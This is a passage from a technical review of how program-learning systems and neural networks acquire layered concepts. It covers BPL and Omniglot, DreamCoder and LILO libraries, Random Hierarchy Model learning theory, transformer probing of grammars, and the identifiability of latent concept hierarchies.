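BPL made slightly fewer errors than people, but the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so people can probably achieve an error rate below 4.5%. The one-stroke result is more informative here because it suggests that dividing characters into strokes accounts for much of BPL's accuracy.

Lake and colleagues also asked judges to tell BPL's drawings from people's, a task in which guessing would score 50%. Judges scored 52% on new examples of a given character, and 49% on new characters invented to suit a foreign alphabet. The second result is weaker than its average suggests, because eight of the 35 judges scored reliably above chance and ten reliably below it. About half could therefore detect a difference, though they disagreed about which drawings looked human.

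When judges watched films of the characters as they were drawn, they scored 59%. This test is better evidence about the hierarchy than the still images are, because different strokes can produce the same picture. BPL's strokes resembled people's, but less closely than its finished drawings did. Lake and colleagues add that BPL does not explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts, such as the bar that some people put through a 7.

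Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) gives explanations that are faithful to the model, because the program a person reads is the same one that makes the drawing. However, the researchers fixed the layers in advance, and the system learned only their contents. The results show that strokes are a good way to describe characters, but they do not show whether a system would discover strokes on its own.

### How later systems compare

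Ordinary neural networks have since reached lower error rates, mostly on easier versions of the test. In *The Omniglot challenge*, a review three years later, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) noted that most new systems chose among characters from different alphabets and learned from many more background characters, including rotated copies. One leading network had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions. When they retrained it on the original task, its error rate was 13.7%, and about 30% with only five background alphabets. The best network in the review had an error rate of 1.5% when choosing among characters from the same alphabet, but it used the enlarged training set.

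*A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) lists accuracies of 97.6% and 98.7% for two network methods from 2018 and 2022. So programs no longer have an advantage in classification, except perhaps when background data are scarce. Much of the difficulty may also be in finding the strokes. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) reports 92.25% accuracy from a simple method that splits characters into strokes and measures the distance between the curves.

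The 2019 review found that networks generating characters often varied them too much or too little. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) later reported convincing new characters from a model with no background training, which weakens Lake and colleagues' argument that such learning needs prior knowledge of the domain. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that tests with human judges do not measure whether the drawings are diverse enough, a gap that affects every system, including BPL. A system that copied the original with a slight wobble might pass.

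In *PenGPT*, Greydanus (2026) trained a small transformer on about half a million handwritten words, without a hand-designed model of strokes. Given one to three words by a new writer, it can continue in that person's handwriting. Unlike in Omniglot, the alphabet is familiar and only the style is new. PenGPT still uses a library of short pen movements, built by merging moves that often occur together. Merging roughly halved the computation but made the model slightly worse at predicting known writers' strokes.

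### Learning a library of definitions

BPL always has the same layers. DreamCoder, a system by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, adds layers as it learns. It starts with some basic functions and typically 100 to 200 tasks, such as sorting a list or copying a drawing, and repeats three phases:

1. *Solve.* It searches for a program for each task, trying the likeliest programs first. A neural network estimates which functions a task will need.
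2. *Abstract.* It looks for fragments that the solutions share and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
3. *Dream.* It runs random programs from the library to make practice tasks, and trains the network on these and on the tasks already solved.

The second phase has to find structure that programs share even when their text differs. In one example, the system had solved "double every number in a list" and "subtract one from every number in a list" with long programs. It rewrote each in equivalent forms until both contained the same fragment, which applies any given function to every item. Programmers call this fragment "map".

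DreamCoder chooses fragments by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. An event with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a more probable program has a shorter description. The best library $L$ minimises

$$\mathrm{DL}(L)+\sum_{x}\min_{\rho}\big[-\log P(x\mid\rho)-\log P(\rho\mid L)\big]$$

The first term is the length of the library. For each task $x$, the system then rewrites the solution using that library and picks the shortest version $\rho$ that still solves the task.

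Counting symbols instead of bits shows why this favours shared definitions. Suppose a five-symbol fragment occurs six times. Writing it out each time takes 30 symbols. Defining it once takes six symbols, including one for its name, and the six calls take one symbol each, for a total of 12. Defining a fragment that occurs only once would take seven symbols instead of five. If every call also has to supply a number, such as how many spokes to draw, the total for six uses rises from 12 to 18.

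Over several cycles, new definitions build on earlier ones. For lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned this chain:

| Function | Result | Earlier functions it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | the items that meet a condition | basic list operations |
| Maximum | the largest number | filter |
| *n*th largest | the number in *n*th place | maximum, filter |

DreamCoder sorted a list by taking the *n*th largest number for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This solution needs five function calls, compared with 32 when Ellis and colleagues rewrote it using only the original functions. The layers show which functions are used to define others, so "maximum" is a component of the sorting program rather than of the sorted list.

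Shorter programs are also much easier to find. Search time grows roughly as the number of plausible functions at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With ten plausible functions, there are $10^{32}$ sequences of 32 calls. If adding 20 library functions shortens the program to five calls, there are 30 choices at each step but only about 24 million sequences.

The library made a large difference. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It also solved nearly all the held-out drawing and block-tower tasks, while versions without the library or without the network never solved more than 60%. For drawing, DreamCoder learned functions for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any drawing around a centre.

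Libraries with more layers tended to produce better results, with a correlation of 0.79. This is weak evidence that depth itself helps, because depth and accuracy both increase during training.

DreamCoder can also generate data. From prices such as $5.70, $2.80 and $7.60, it inferred a pattern that produced $2.40 and $3.30.

### What language models have changed

DreamCoder does not name its functions in English, so someone has to read the code to see that one of them returns a maximum. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) note that this takes expertise. In their system, LILO, a language model proposes programs from task descriptions, a separate algorithm finds the fragments that shorten these programs most, and a language model names and explains each fragment.

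One learned chain of functions begins with "a or e or i or o or u", which the model named `vowel_regex`. "Not `vowel_regex`" then defines a consonant, and another function uses that definition to replace consonants. Grand and colleagues note that a blind search for the vowels would have to try $26^5$ combinations of letters, nearly 12 million. The language model had already learned what a vowel is from text that people wrote, which largely explains why the function matches a human concept.

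Naming the functions helped the language model as well as the reader. The model solved fewer tasks when the functions in its prompt were unnamed. But a good name can hide a poor definition. For example, defining "consonant" as "not a vowel" works only if the input contains only letters, because digits and hyphens aren't vowels either.

Since 2023, researchers have also had language models propose hypotheses in ordinary language. Given the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, a model might suggest "a power of 2" and "an even number". It then translates each suggestion into Python so that a computer can check it against the examples and weigh it against the others. The hypotheses are readable from the start, but this method doesn't build a shared library by itself.

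*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that systems that prompt a language model for reusable functions seldom called the functions they had stored. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model propose several rewritings of a group of programs. Of the rewritings that passed at least as many tests as the original, they kept the one with the shortest description. On programming-contest solutions, this cut the description length by 47%. The library functions averaged about five calls each, though 38% had only one.

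Models can now write programs for pictures too, with mixed results. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025) describes a model trained to turn images of modern Chinese characters into programs that draw curves. The model could also reconstruct ancient oracle bone characters, which it had not seen in training. In *Coding the Visual World* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a program that simulated brush strokes, based on an image of a handwritten page. The program captured how strokes form symbols but not how symbols form words, so its output looked like handwriting but had no meaning.

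### Why short programs can be hard to read

A program is readable when each definition is short, uses a few familiar functions and has an accurate name. Minimizing description length encourages only some of these properties. Kovačič and colleagues give the example of Perl Golf, a game in which programmers write the shortest Perl program they can, with famously incomprehensible results.

Their remedy is to measure length with a language model. Code to which the model assigns high probability counts as short, even if it has more symbols. This favours code that resembles what people write, and it may explain why functions that are called only once survive, since a plain symbol count would reject them. It also builds human habits into the measure of simplicity.

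The choice of starting functions has a similar effect. The program for a wheel will be different if "turn by an angle" is a basic function than if the library has only coordinates. Parab lists which concepts to build in and which to learn as an open question. Starting with very little is possible but takes a lot of computation. DreamCoder started with a few functions from the 1959 language Lisp and rebuilt the standard tools of functional programming, using about a year of processor time for 20 introductory exercises. Ellis and colleagues concluded that it is better to build in broadly useful functions and learn the specialised ones.

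### Modular induction

DreamCoder also benefits because researchers have already divided its world into tasks. *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it* (2025), a December post on the forum LessWrong, addresses how to find concepts when there is only one undivided world to describe. The author wants a world model whose parts map to human concepts and visibly combine into larger ones. One could then give an AI system a goal such as "maximise the mass of diamonds" by pointing to the part that stands for diamonds.

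The first attempt uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that follow fixed rules. The algorithm stores each repeated pattern once as a prototype and replaces the copies with pointers. Prototypes can contain other prototypes, so a "beehive with tail" can reuse the "beehive". This should work for exact copies. But the tail can be attached in four ways, and the algorithm would treat the results as unrelated patterns. It would do even worse with oak trees, because no two match atom for atom.

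The second attempt allows inexact copies. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $y$ into $x$. A concept with prototype $P$ and instances $I_1, I_2, \dots$ costs

$$K(P)+\sum_i\big[K(I_i\mid P)+c_i\big]$$

where $c_i$ covers details such as position. The cheapest solution turns out to be useless, because it has a single prototype, the entire world, with a single instance. One large program can share code among everything it describes, so cutting it into separate concepts never makes the total shorter.

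The third attempt replaces prototypes with functions that generate instances, and limits each function's complexity to a threshold $\theta$. A function can call simpler ones without their complexity being counted again, so complex things need several layers of functions. The author argues that people also have a limit on how many interacting parts a concept can have, which is why we explain an aeroplane through ideas such as lift. The threshold resembles the entropy cap in information lattice learning.

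This version has a loophole. One function, or several small ones together, could interpret a programming language. One long program, passed as input, could then describe the whole world, because the input's length is unlimited. Limiting the input too would make it impossible to describe things that really are complicated. The author does not know how to choose $\theta$ or close the loophole, and describes the problem as unsolved.

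One reader replied that the shortest description of the world would have to reuse functions, so it would be roughly modular anyway. On this view, researchers should train models as usual and look for the concepts afterwards, as they do with sparse autoencoders. That may be right, but a description could be short without making clear where one concept ends and the next begins.

### Raw images and text

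Program learning has worked best on data with little irrelevant detail, such as pen strokes, lists and simple drawings, but Ellis and colleagues say that much real-world data is far messier. *Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (2024) reports that even in Omniglot, some very complex characters may exceed its method's limits on program length and number of strokes.

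A photograph of a bicycle is much harder to write as a program, because most of its pixels depend on lighting, background and dirt. Most of an exact program for the photograph would describe those details, and a program for the bicycle alone needs some way to treat them as noise. The modular induction post suggests that the answer may be to discard uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything. Description length alone cannot determine which details to discard, because it counts a bit of information about mud on the tyre the same as a bit about the frame.

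## Do ordinary neural networks learn layered rules, and in what order?

Training an ordinary neural network only adjusts its weights so that it labels, predicts or denoises its examples better. The network has no library of definitions and does not search for short programs, but it might still learn layered rules. This is very hard to check with photographs or English text, because nobody has the full list of correct rules. Researchers therefore invent artificial languages, train networks on them and compare what the networks learned with the rules that define those languages.

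### A small language with known rules

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that rewrite each symbol as a string of simpler symbols. Generation starts from one symbol at the top and stops when only visible symbols remain. The rewriting steps form a tree. If the rules have probabilities, the grammar is a generative model. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out that such grammars can link symbols at any distance, but in general nobody can work out their statistics exactly.

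Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced a simpler family for which the calculations are possible, the Random Hierarchy Model. Four numbers define it:

- The depth $L$ is the number of levels of rules.
- The branching $s$ is the number of symbols that each symbol turns into, so every finished string has $s^L$ visible symbols.
- The vocabulary $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level.
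- Each hidden symbol can turn into any of $m$ strings, all equally likely. These interchangeable strings are called synonyms.

The rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed. No two symbols can produce the same string, so each valid string has only one tree. The tree is a hierarchy of parts, and each set of synonyms is a concept because the grammar treats the synonyms alike.

Here is a language with $v=3$, $m=2$, $s=2$ and $L=3$:

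| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| 3 (top) | A → PQ or RR; B → QP or PR; C → RQ or QQ |
| 2 | P → XY or ZX; Q → YY or XZ; R → ZZ or YX |
| 1 | X → ab or ca; Y → bb or ac; Z → cb or ba |

Starting from A, we might get PQ, then XYXZ, then abbbcacb. This takes seven choices of rule: one at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom. With three possible starting symbols and two options for each choice, the language has $3\times 2^7=384$ valid strings, out of $3^8=6{,}561$ possible strings of eight letters.

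The bottom rules alone allow 1,296 strings, and the bottom and middle rules together allow 576. A model that had learned only the bottom rules, and otherwise generated strings at random, would get every pair of letters right but produce a fully valid string only 30% of the time.

### Finding the hidden symbols

A network trained on this language gets strings such as abbbcacb, but never X or P. It could still learn that ab and ca belong to the same group. In the first half of a string, the pair after ab is bb, ac, cb or ba, each a quarter of the time. The same is true after ca, because both pairs come from X and their surroundings depend only on X. After bb or ac, the next pair is instead bb, ac, ab or ca.

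A learner can therefore group pairs that have the same surroundings and replace each group with a new symbol. This turns eight letters into four symbols, and repeating the procedure at each higher level leaves two symbols and then one. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) formulates this procedure as an explicit clustering algorithm and proves that it recovers the hidden levels.

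*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes the same mechanism in diffusion models and in networks that classify strings or predict the next token. How much data each needs depends on how strong the statistical traces of a hidden symbol are.

### Classifiers

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to name the top symbol, or class, of a string. They counted the task as learned once the error rate fell below a tenth of the rate for guessing. With $n_c$ classes, deep networks needed about

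$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L$$

training strings when $m$ is large. For example, with eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms per symbol, pairs and three levels, the law gives 4,096 strings out of a possible 16.8 million. Networks with only two layers needed a sizeable fraction of all possible strings, even for a language with two levels.

The law follows from counting how the training strings that contain a given pair at a given position are divided among the classes. Synonyms have the same class shares, while other pairs usually have slightly different ones. The relative size of those differences is about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. With only $P$ strings, the random error is about $\sqrt{n_c mv/P}$, which falls to the size of the differences when $P$ reaches $n_c m^L$.

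To test whether networks group synonyms, the team swapped pairs for their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. With about the predicted number of training examples, activity from the second layer upward stopped responding to the swaps. The team also built a version of the language in which no single group of symbols gave any information about the class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all strings. So a hierarchy has to leave traces in simple statistics for training to pick it up.

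These classifiers became insensitive to synonyms at every level at the same training-set size, rather than learning the lower levels first. A likely reason is that the bottom level is furthest from the class label and so has the weakest relation to it. Once there is enough data to group the bottom strings, there is more than enough for the levels above.

### Diffusion models learn from the bottom up

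Diffusion models learned low-level rules before higher-level ones. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model, had each model generate 1,024 new strings, and checked which rules those strings followed. With little training data, the strings followed only the lowest-level rules, but they followed higher-level rules too as the training set grew. The order was the same when the researchers trained a model on fresh strings and tracked it during a single run.

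The number of examples needed to learn the rules at level $\ell$ grows as

$$P_\ell\sim v\,m^{\ell+1}$$

so each further level takes about $m$ times as much data. This comes from the same kind of comparison as before. To restore a noisy letter, the network can use the hidden symbols nearby. The relation between a letter and a group of hidden symbols whose closest shared ancestor is at level $\ell$ has a strength of about $1/\sqrt{v^3m^{\ell+2}}$, while the sampling error is about $1/\sqrt{v^2mP}$. Close relatives in the tree have a strong relation, which shows up early, and distant relatives have a weak one. The lowest rules need only about $vm$ examples, because the network can simply memorise which short strings occur.

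The amount of data needed is small compared with the number of possible strings of letters. If $s=2$, doubling the length of the strings adds one level and multiplies the data needed by $m$, but squares the number of possible strings.

There is good evidence, but no proof, that grouping is the mechanism. In two-level languages, the amount of data needed grew with $m$ in the same way for a simple clustering program and the diffusion model. As the training set grew, the model's internal activity also became insensitive to synonyms at higher and higher levels. But Favero and colleagues assume that the network learns a level once the relevant statistics become detectable. They derive the link between these statistics and training only for a single step in a much simpler network.

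A model can also produce valid strings without having learned the rules. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained a diffusion model on 1,024 strings from a language with five levels, $v=16$ and $m=3$. By the law above, level 2 needs about 430 strings, level 3 about 1,300, level 4 about 3,900 and level 5 about 11,700. Errors at the two lowest levels fell early in training, one after the other. Errors at levels 4 and 5 became small only when the model began to copy its training strings. Someone who checked only whether the output was valid would have concluded that the model had learned all five levels.

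Copying started later with larger training sets, at a time roughly proportional to the number of examples. Before it started, two models trained on separate sets of strings gave almost the same outputs, which suggests that they had learned from the language as a whole and not from their particular examples. A model trained on too little data therefore goes through a period when it has learned the lower rules but has not yet memorised anything, and this would be the time to look for those rules inside it.

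### Adding noise to images and removing it

The experiments mentioned earlier, in which an image changes class but keeps some of its details, come from Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, added noise for up to 1,000 steps, and used a diffusion model to remove the noise. They then passed the original and new images through a separate classifier and measured how similar its activity was for the two images at each layer.

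With a little noise, only the early layers, which respond to local detail, changed much. At about half the maximum noise, similarity in the class scores dropped sharply, while similarity in the early layers kept falling smoothly. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar. In one pair of images, the original car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

The team showed that the Random Hierarchy Model gives the same pattern. If the rules are known, one can calculate the exact probability of each hidden symbol given a noisy string. Let $f=m/v^{s-1}$ be the share of all possible $s$-symbol strings that the rules allow. A symbol has $s$ parts that noise might change, and a changed part yields another allowed string with probability about $f$. Going up one level therefore multiplies a small error by about $sf$.

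If $sf$ is below 1, neighbouring symbols correct small errors from level to level up the hierarchy, so the class survives until the noise passes a threshold and is then lost suddenly. For example, $sf$ is 0.5 when $v=32$, $m=8$ and $s=2$. In our three-letter language, $f$ is 6/9 and $sf$ is 1.33, so errors would grow at each level because too many strings are valid for the context to reveal a mistake.

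A sudden change of class is weak evidence for a hierarchy, because data that form separate clusters produce it too. The survival of low-level details after the change is better evidence, and Sclocchi and colleagues found that cluster models without layers could not reproduce it. However, they used the classifier's layers as a stand-in for levels of structure in the images. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that images have layered structure, but it does not identify any particular rule or concept. Whether a noise level can define a level of abstraction is a separate question.

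### Transformers trained on harder grammars

In the Random Hierarchy Model, every group of symbols has the same length, so a learner always knows where one ends. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used grammars in which a symbol turns into two or three others. Strings can run to 729 symbols, often with only three different visible symbols, and even someone who knows the rules may need to read a long stretch of a string before deciding how to divide it into groups. Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers the size of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next symbol. The models learned to write varied strings, most of which followed the grammar without error.

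They then tested whether the hidden tree could be recovered from the models' last layer. A linear probe is a simple weighted sum, trained with the correct answers, that predicts something from a network's activity. Here it predicted which hidden symbol stood above each visible one. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on the hardest of the seven main grammars, from the level nearest the text to the level just below the top:

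| Network | Lowest | | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Newer encoding of positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa (trained to fill gaps) | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Training added information about the tree, although the training data didn't include the hidden symbols. This information appeared gradually, level by level, both across the layers and over training. At the highest level, DeBERTa scored 77.5%, compared with 68.6% for an untrained network with random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that filling a gap usually requires only the nearby symbols, so DeBERTa could do its training task without learning much about the upper levels.

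The probe could find the hidden symbol for a part of the tree in the activity at the position where that part ends, or right next to it. The models also attended strongly from the end of one part to the end of the adjacent part. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, the textbook way to parse such strings, which works out short stretches first, stores the results and uses them to work out longer stretches.

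The comparison is plausible but goes further than the probe results support. In the fixed-attention network, each position takes fixed averages over earlier positions, so its attention cannot focus on the ends of parts, yet the probe recovered the tree from it just as well. The attention pattern may help the ordinary models, but the tree information does not depend on it. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

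*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that transformers can represent grammars of limited depth. The proof uses attention heads set by hand, so it does not show whether training would find that solution.

### A proof of layer-by-layer learning

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a deep convolutional network can find the hierarchy. The network applies the same weights to every group of symbols in a layer, and it can learn to classify strings from roughly $m^L$ examples, consistent with the experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues.

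The conditions are stricter than in ordinary training. The researchers know $s$, build the network to match the tree, and train one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the text. Each layer learns to predict the class directly from the first group of symbols at its level. They also assume that strings from different hidden symbols go with measurably different classes, which they show is likely for random rules in certain ranges of $m$, $v$, $s$ and $L$.

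Even so, the network does not recover the grammar. Ren and colleagues state that without access to the hidden symbols, "exact recovery of the production rules is impossible in general". One reason is trivial, since swapping the names X and Y throughout our language would leave every string unchanged. But the groups themselves can also be undetermined. If the higher rules always allowed X and Y in the same places and equally often, the pairs ab, ca, bb and ac would have identical surroundings, and grouping ab with bb would explain the data as well as grouping ab with ca. The theorem excludes such cases through its assumption about different classes, but a real dataset could contain them.

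Each layer learns a proxy for the hidden symbol, namely the probability of each class given the string it has seen. For the first pair of letters in our language, the proxies are:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | X | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| bb or ac | Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| cb or ba | Z | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The layer's output is close to (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) for both ab and ca, which tells us that the two strings are interchangeable. But the layer contains a forecast of the class, not the rule "X turns into ab or ca". We have to reconstruct the rule by finding which strings share a forecast.

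The proxies also depend on the task. Suppose we trained the network only to predict whether the class is A. The forecasts for X and Y would both be 0.25, so the layer would treat ab, ca, bb and ac as one group. It would lose the distinction between X and Y, which the next level needs. The grouping would therefore be an accurate description of the network but not of the language.

Reading a layer as a rule is therefore risky, even when the network performs perfectly and the data come from a tree. A safer claim is that the layer treats certain strings as alike for the task it was trained on, which we can check by swapping them. Favero and colleagues suggest grouping strings explicitly, level by level, on real text. They expect the resulting model to be worse than a diffusion model but easier to control and interpret.

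### Natural text and images

Favero and colleagues looked for the same order of learning in real data. They trained a diffusion language model with about 165 million parameters on roughly ten billion tokens of web text. Up to about 70 million training tokens, the words it generated had no measurable relation to one another. After a billion tokens, short stretches made sense but whole sentences did not, and after ten billion the text was coherent over longer distances. An image model trained on small ImageNet pictures first produced textures, then vague regions of colour, then object-like parts and finally recognisable scenes.

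A trained model generates an image in the reverse order. In the Stable Diffusion experiments described earlier, the layout settled first and the texture last. A model can therefore learn fine detail first and still generate it last, so we cannot infer the order of learning from the order of generation.

The results fit the theory, but they also fit simpler accounts. In almost any data, nearby words and pixels are more strongly related than distant ones, so a model that learned the strongest relations first would become coherent over longer and longer distances without building a tree. The numerical laws are also hard to test outside artificial languages, because nobody knows $m$ or $L$ for photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues tried values that seemed reasonable for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and predicted that a network would need between 1,000 and 30,000 images. Real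 networks need a number in that range, but the range is wide and depends on the values the team chose.

Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, repeatedly adding and removing noise. In sparse artificial languages, where the rules allow few strings, small amounts of noise at each step changed low-level features faster than high-level ones. With large enough amounts, the high-level features changed faster. The team found the same reversal in images and in natural text, where they used the layers of a separate language model to represent the levels. A predicted reversal is less likely to happen by chance than a predicted growth in coherence. But errors from the model generating the text built up, and the text became nonsense after about 300 masked tokens, so the text experiment covers only short chains.

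Real languages also use their rules very unevenly. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) recounts that in large text collections, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank among common words and falls faster among rare ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies a version of the Random Hierarchy Model in which the rules at one level have similarly uneven frequencies. The rate at which a classifier's errors fall with more data then depends on how uneven the rule frequencies are, while the rate for next-token prediction still depends on the hierarchy.

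Uneven frequencies also affect which rules a generative model seems to have. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings from such a language. The models memorised strings made of common pieces first, even when no training string appeared twice. During an intermediate period, they also produced the common pieces too often. Image models behaved similarly. A hierarchy extracted during this intermediate period would overstate the common rules, and a rule's level would not be enough to predict when the model learns it. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* likewise describes learning as stepwise in the artificial language but smoother in natural data.

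Some of the artificial grammars are harder to learn than a grammar derived from real English sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a grammar derived from a standard collection of parsed English sentences produces strings averaging only 28 tokens, with little ambiguity, and that a network with about 100,000 parameters can learn it. But that grammar covers only how types of words and phrases combine, so learning it is far from learning English.

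Other features of natural data fit a tree poorly. In the Random Hierarchy Model, once two symbols are chosen, each expands into simpler ones independently of the other. But the two wheels of a bicycle usually have the same size, colour and style of rim. A context-free grammar can enforce this match only by having a separate symbol for every kind of wheel, such as "small black wheel with a deep rim", and a separate bicycle rule for each. A network trained on pictures of bicycles might instead represent the shared style once and use it for both wheels. A tree of parts would then leave out the shared style that the network had learned.

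## When do the data allow only one hierarchy?

One hierarchy could explain a bicycle's matching wheels with a single hidden variable for their shared style, while another could use a separate bicycle rule for every kind of wheel. If both hierarchies give the same distribution of pictures, no number of pictures can show which one is right.

*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which two latent variables are merged into one. Suppose one variable records whether a bicycle has drop or flat handlebars, and another records whether it has several gears or one. We can replace them with a single variable that has four states, one for each combination. If each state has the same probability as its combination and produces the same pictures, the distribution of pictures does not change, even though the model now has one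 concept instead of two.

Latent variables are identifiable if the stated assumptions rule this out. Any two models that meet the assumptions and give the same distribution of data must then have the same latent variables, up to relabelling. With $z$ for the true variables and $\hat z$ for the learned ones, this means

$$\hat z_i=h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$$

where $\pi$ reorders the variables and each $h_i$ is an invertible function. The learned model may list gears before handlebars, or measure wheels in inches instead of centimetres. It may not mix handlebars and gears in one variable.

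Without suitable assumptions, the data never allow only one hierarchy, because the merged model is always available. Under such assumptions, Kong and various co-authors have proved identifiability both for hierarchies in which abstract concepts cause concrete ones and for hierarchies in which concrete concepts cause abstract ones.

### Concepts as causes of their parts

In the 2024 paper, a dog's breed influences its eyes and its nose, which is why certain eyes tend to go with certain noses. The model of an image is

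$$x=g(d,c)$$

Here $d$ is a set of discrete concepts that affect the image directly, such as the type of eyes, and $c$ is a set of continuous properties, such as size, lighting and angle. Higher-level discrete variables, such as breed, affect the image only through $d$. The theory assumes that $g$ loses no information, so each image could have come from only one combination of $d$ and $c$.

Three conditions exclude most rival hierarchies:

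- *No twins.* Two latent variables cannot have exactly the same neighbours in the graph, which excludes redundant copies.
- *Maximality.* It must be impossible to split a latent variable into two without creating twins or contradicting the independences in the data. This excludes the merged handlebar-and-gear variable.
- *Non-subset.* If two concepts affect the image directly, each must affect some part of it that the other leaves alone.

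Kong and colleagues defend the non-subset condition by noting that low-level concepts such as ears and eyes often do not overlap. That is reasonable for ears and eyes, but a rim's colour and its shine affect the same pixels.

They also assume that every combination of concept values has some chance of occurring. Strict rules break this assumption. In the three-letter language of the previous section, X never turns into bb, so the theorem does not cover that grammar, even though neural networks can learn such grammars.

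The argument has two stages. The first recovers the concepts that affect the image directly. For example, suppose bicycles have two kinds of handlebars and two kinds of gearing. If we fix both and vary the lighting and camera angle, we get a connected cloud of possible pictures. The four combinations give four clouds, which never touch because each picture has only one possible combination of causes. A rival model cannot divide one cloud between two of its own states, because the cloud is connected. It also cannot cover two clouds with one state, because it would have to give some probability to pictures in the gap between them. It must therefore have the same four states.

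We can then use an existing theorem to split the four states into two variables. If we look only at the handlebars in the pictures, we find two clouds instead of four, and the same is true of the gears, so the four states form a two-by-two grid. This step needs the non-subset condition because each concept has to show up somewhere without the other.

The second stage finds the concepts higher up, using tables of how often the lower ones occur together. Suppose half of all bicycles are road bikes and half are mountain bikes, but we cannot observe which is which. Road bikes have drop, flat or riser handlebars with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and slick, mixed or knobbly tyres with the same probabilities. For mountain bikes, both lists are reversed. Within each kind, handlebars and tyres are independent. Overall, we would see these frequencies:

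| | Slick | Mixed | Knobbly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.325 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| Flat | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Riser | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.325 |

The middle row is exactly a ninth of the sum of the other two because only two hidden states connect handlebars to tyres. If no row were a combination of the others, we would need at least three hidden states. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that a property of the table called its non-negative rank equals the number of states in the smallest set of variables that separates two groups.

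One table shows how many hidden states there must be, but not where they belong in the hierarchy. The algorithm therefore builds the graph by comparing many tables. This works if each hidden variable has enough neighbours and no three variables are all directly linked to each other. Even then, the algorithm recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence, so the directions of some arrows may remain unknown. It also merges some redundant layers that it cannot distinguish using the tables.

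The team tested the method on artificial data from known graphs and scored it with F1, which is 1 if the method finds every true link and no false ones. On nine graphs with continuous data, it scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while an earlier method that cannot represent higher-level concepts scored between 0.63 and 0.69. On seven other graphs, the researchers supplied the lowest-level concepts directly. The method scored between 0.73 and 1.0 on these, and a method designed for linear relations scored between 0 and 0.63. The method scored 0.75 or less on three of the seven graphs, and only two of the seven broke the theorem's conditions, so it made mistakes on at least one graph that met them.

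These results show that the algorithm works on small graphs when the data fit the theory. All the hidden variables had only two states, and Kong and colleagues warn that the search can require a lot of computation for large graphs.

### Concepts as effects of their parts

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) reverse the direction of causation. In their model, a high-level concept is an effect of its parts, and it selects which combinations of parts we observe.

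Suppose a workshop has wheels in two sizes, and someone picks a front wheel and a rear wheel at random, so their sizes are independent. If the workshop builds a bicycle only when the wheels match, then in any finished bicycle we can tell the size of the rear wheel from the front one. This dependence arises because we look only at the matching pairs, not because one wheel influenced the other or a hidden style controlled both.

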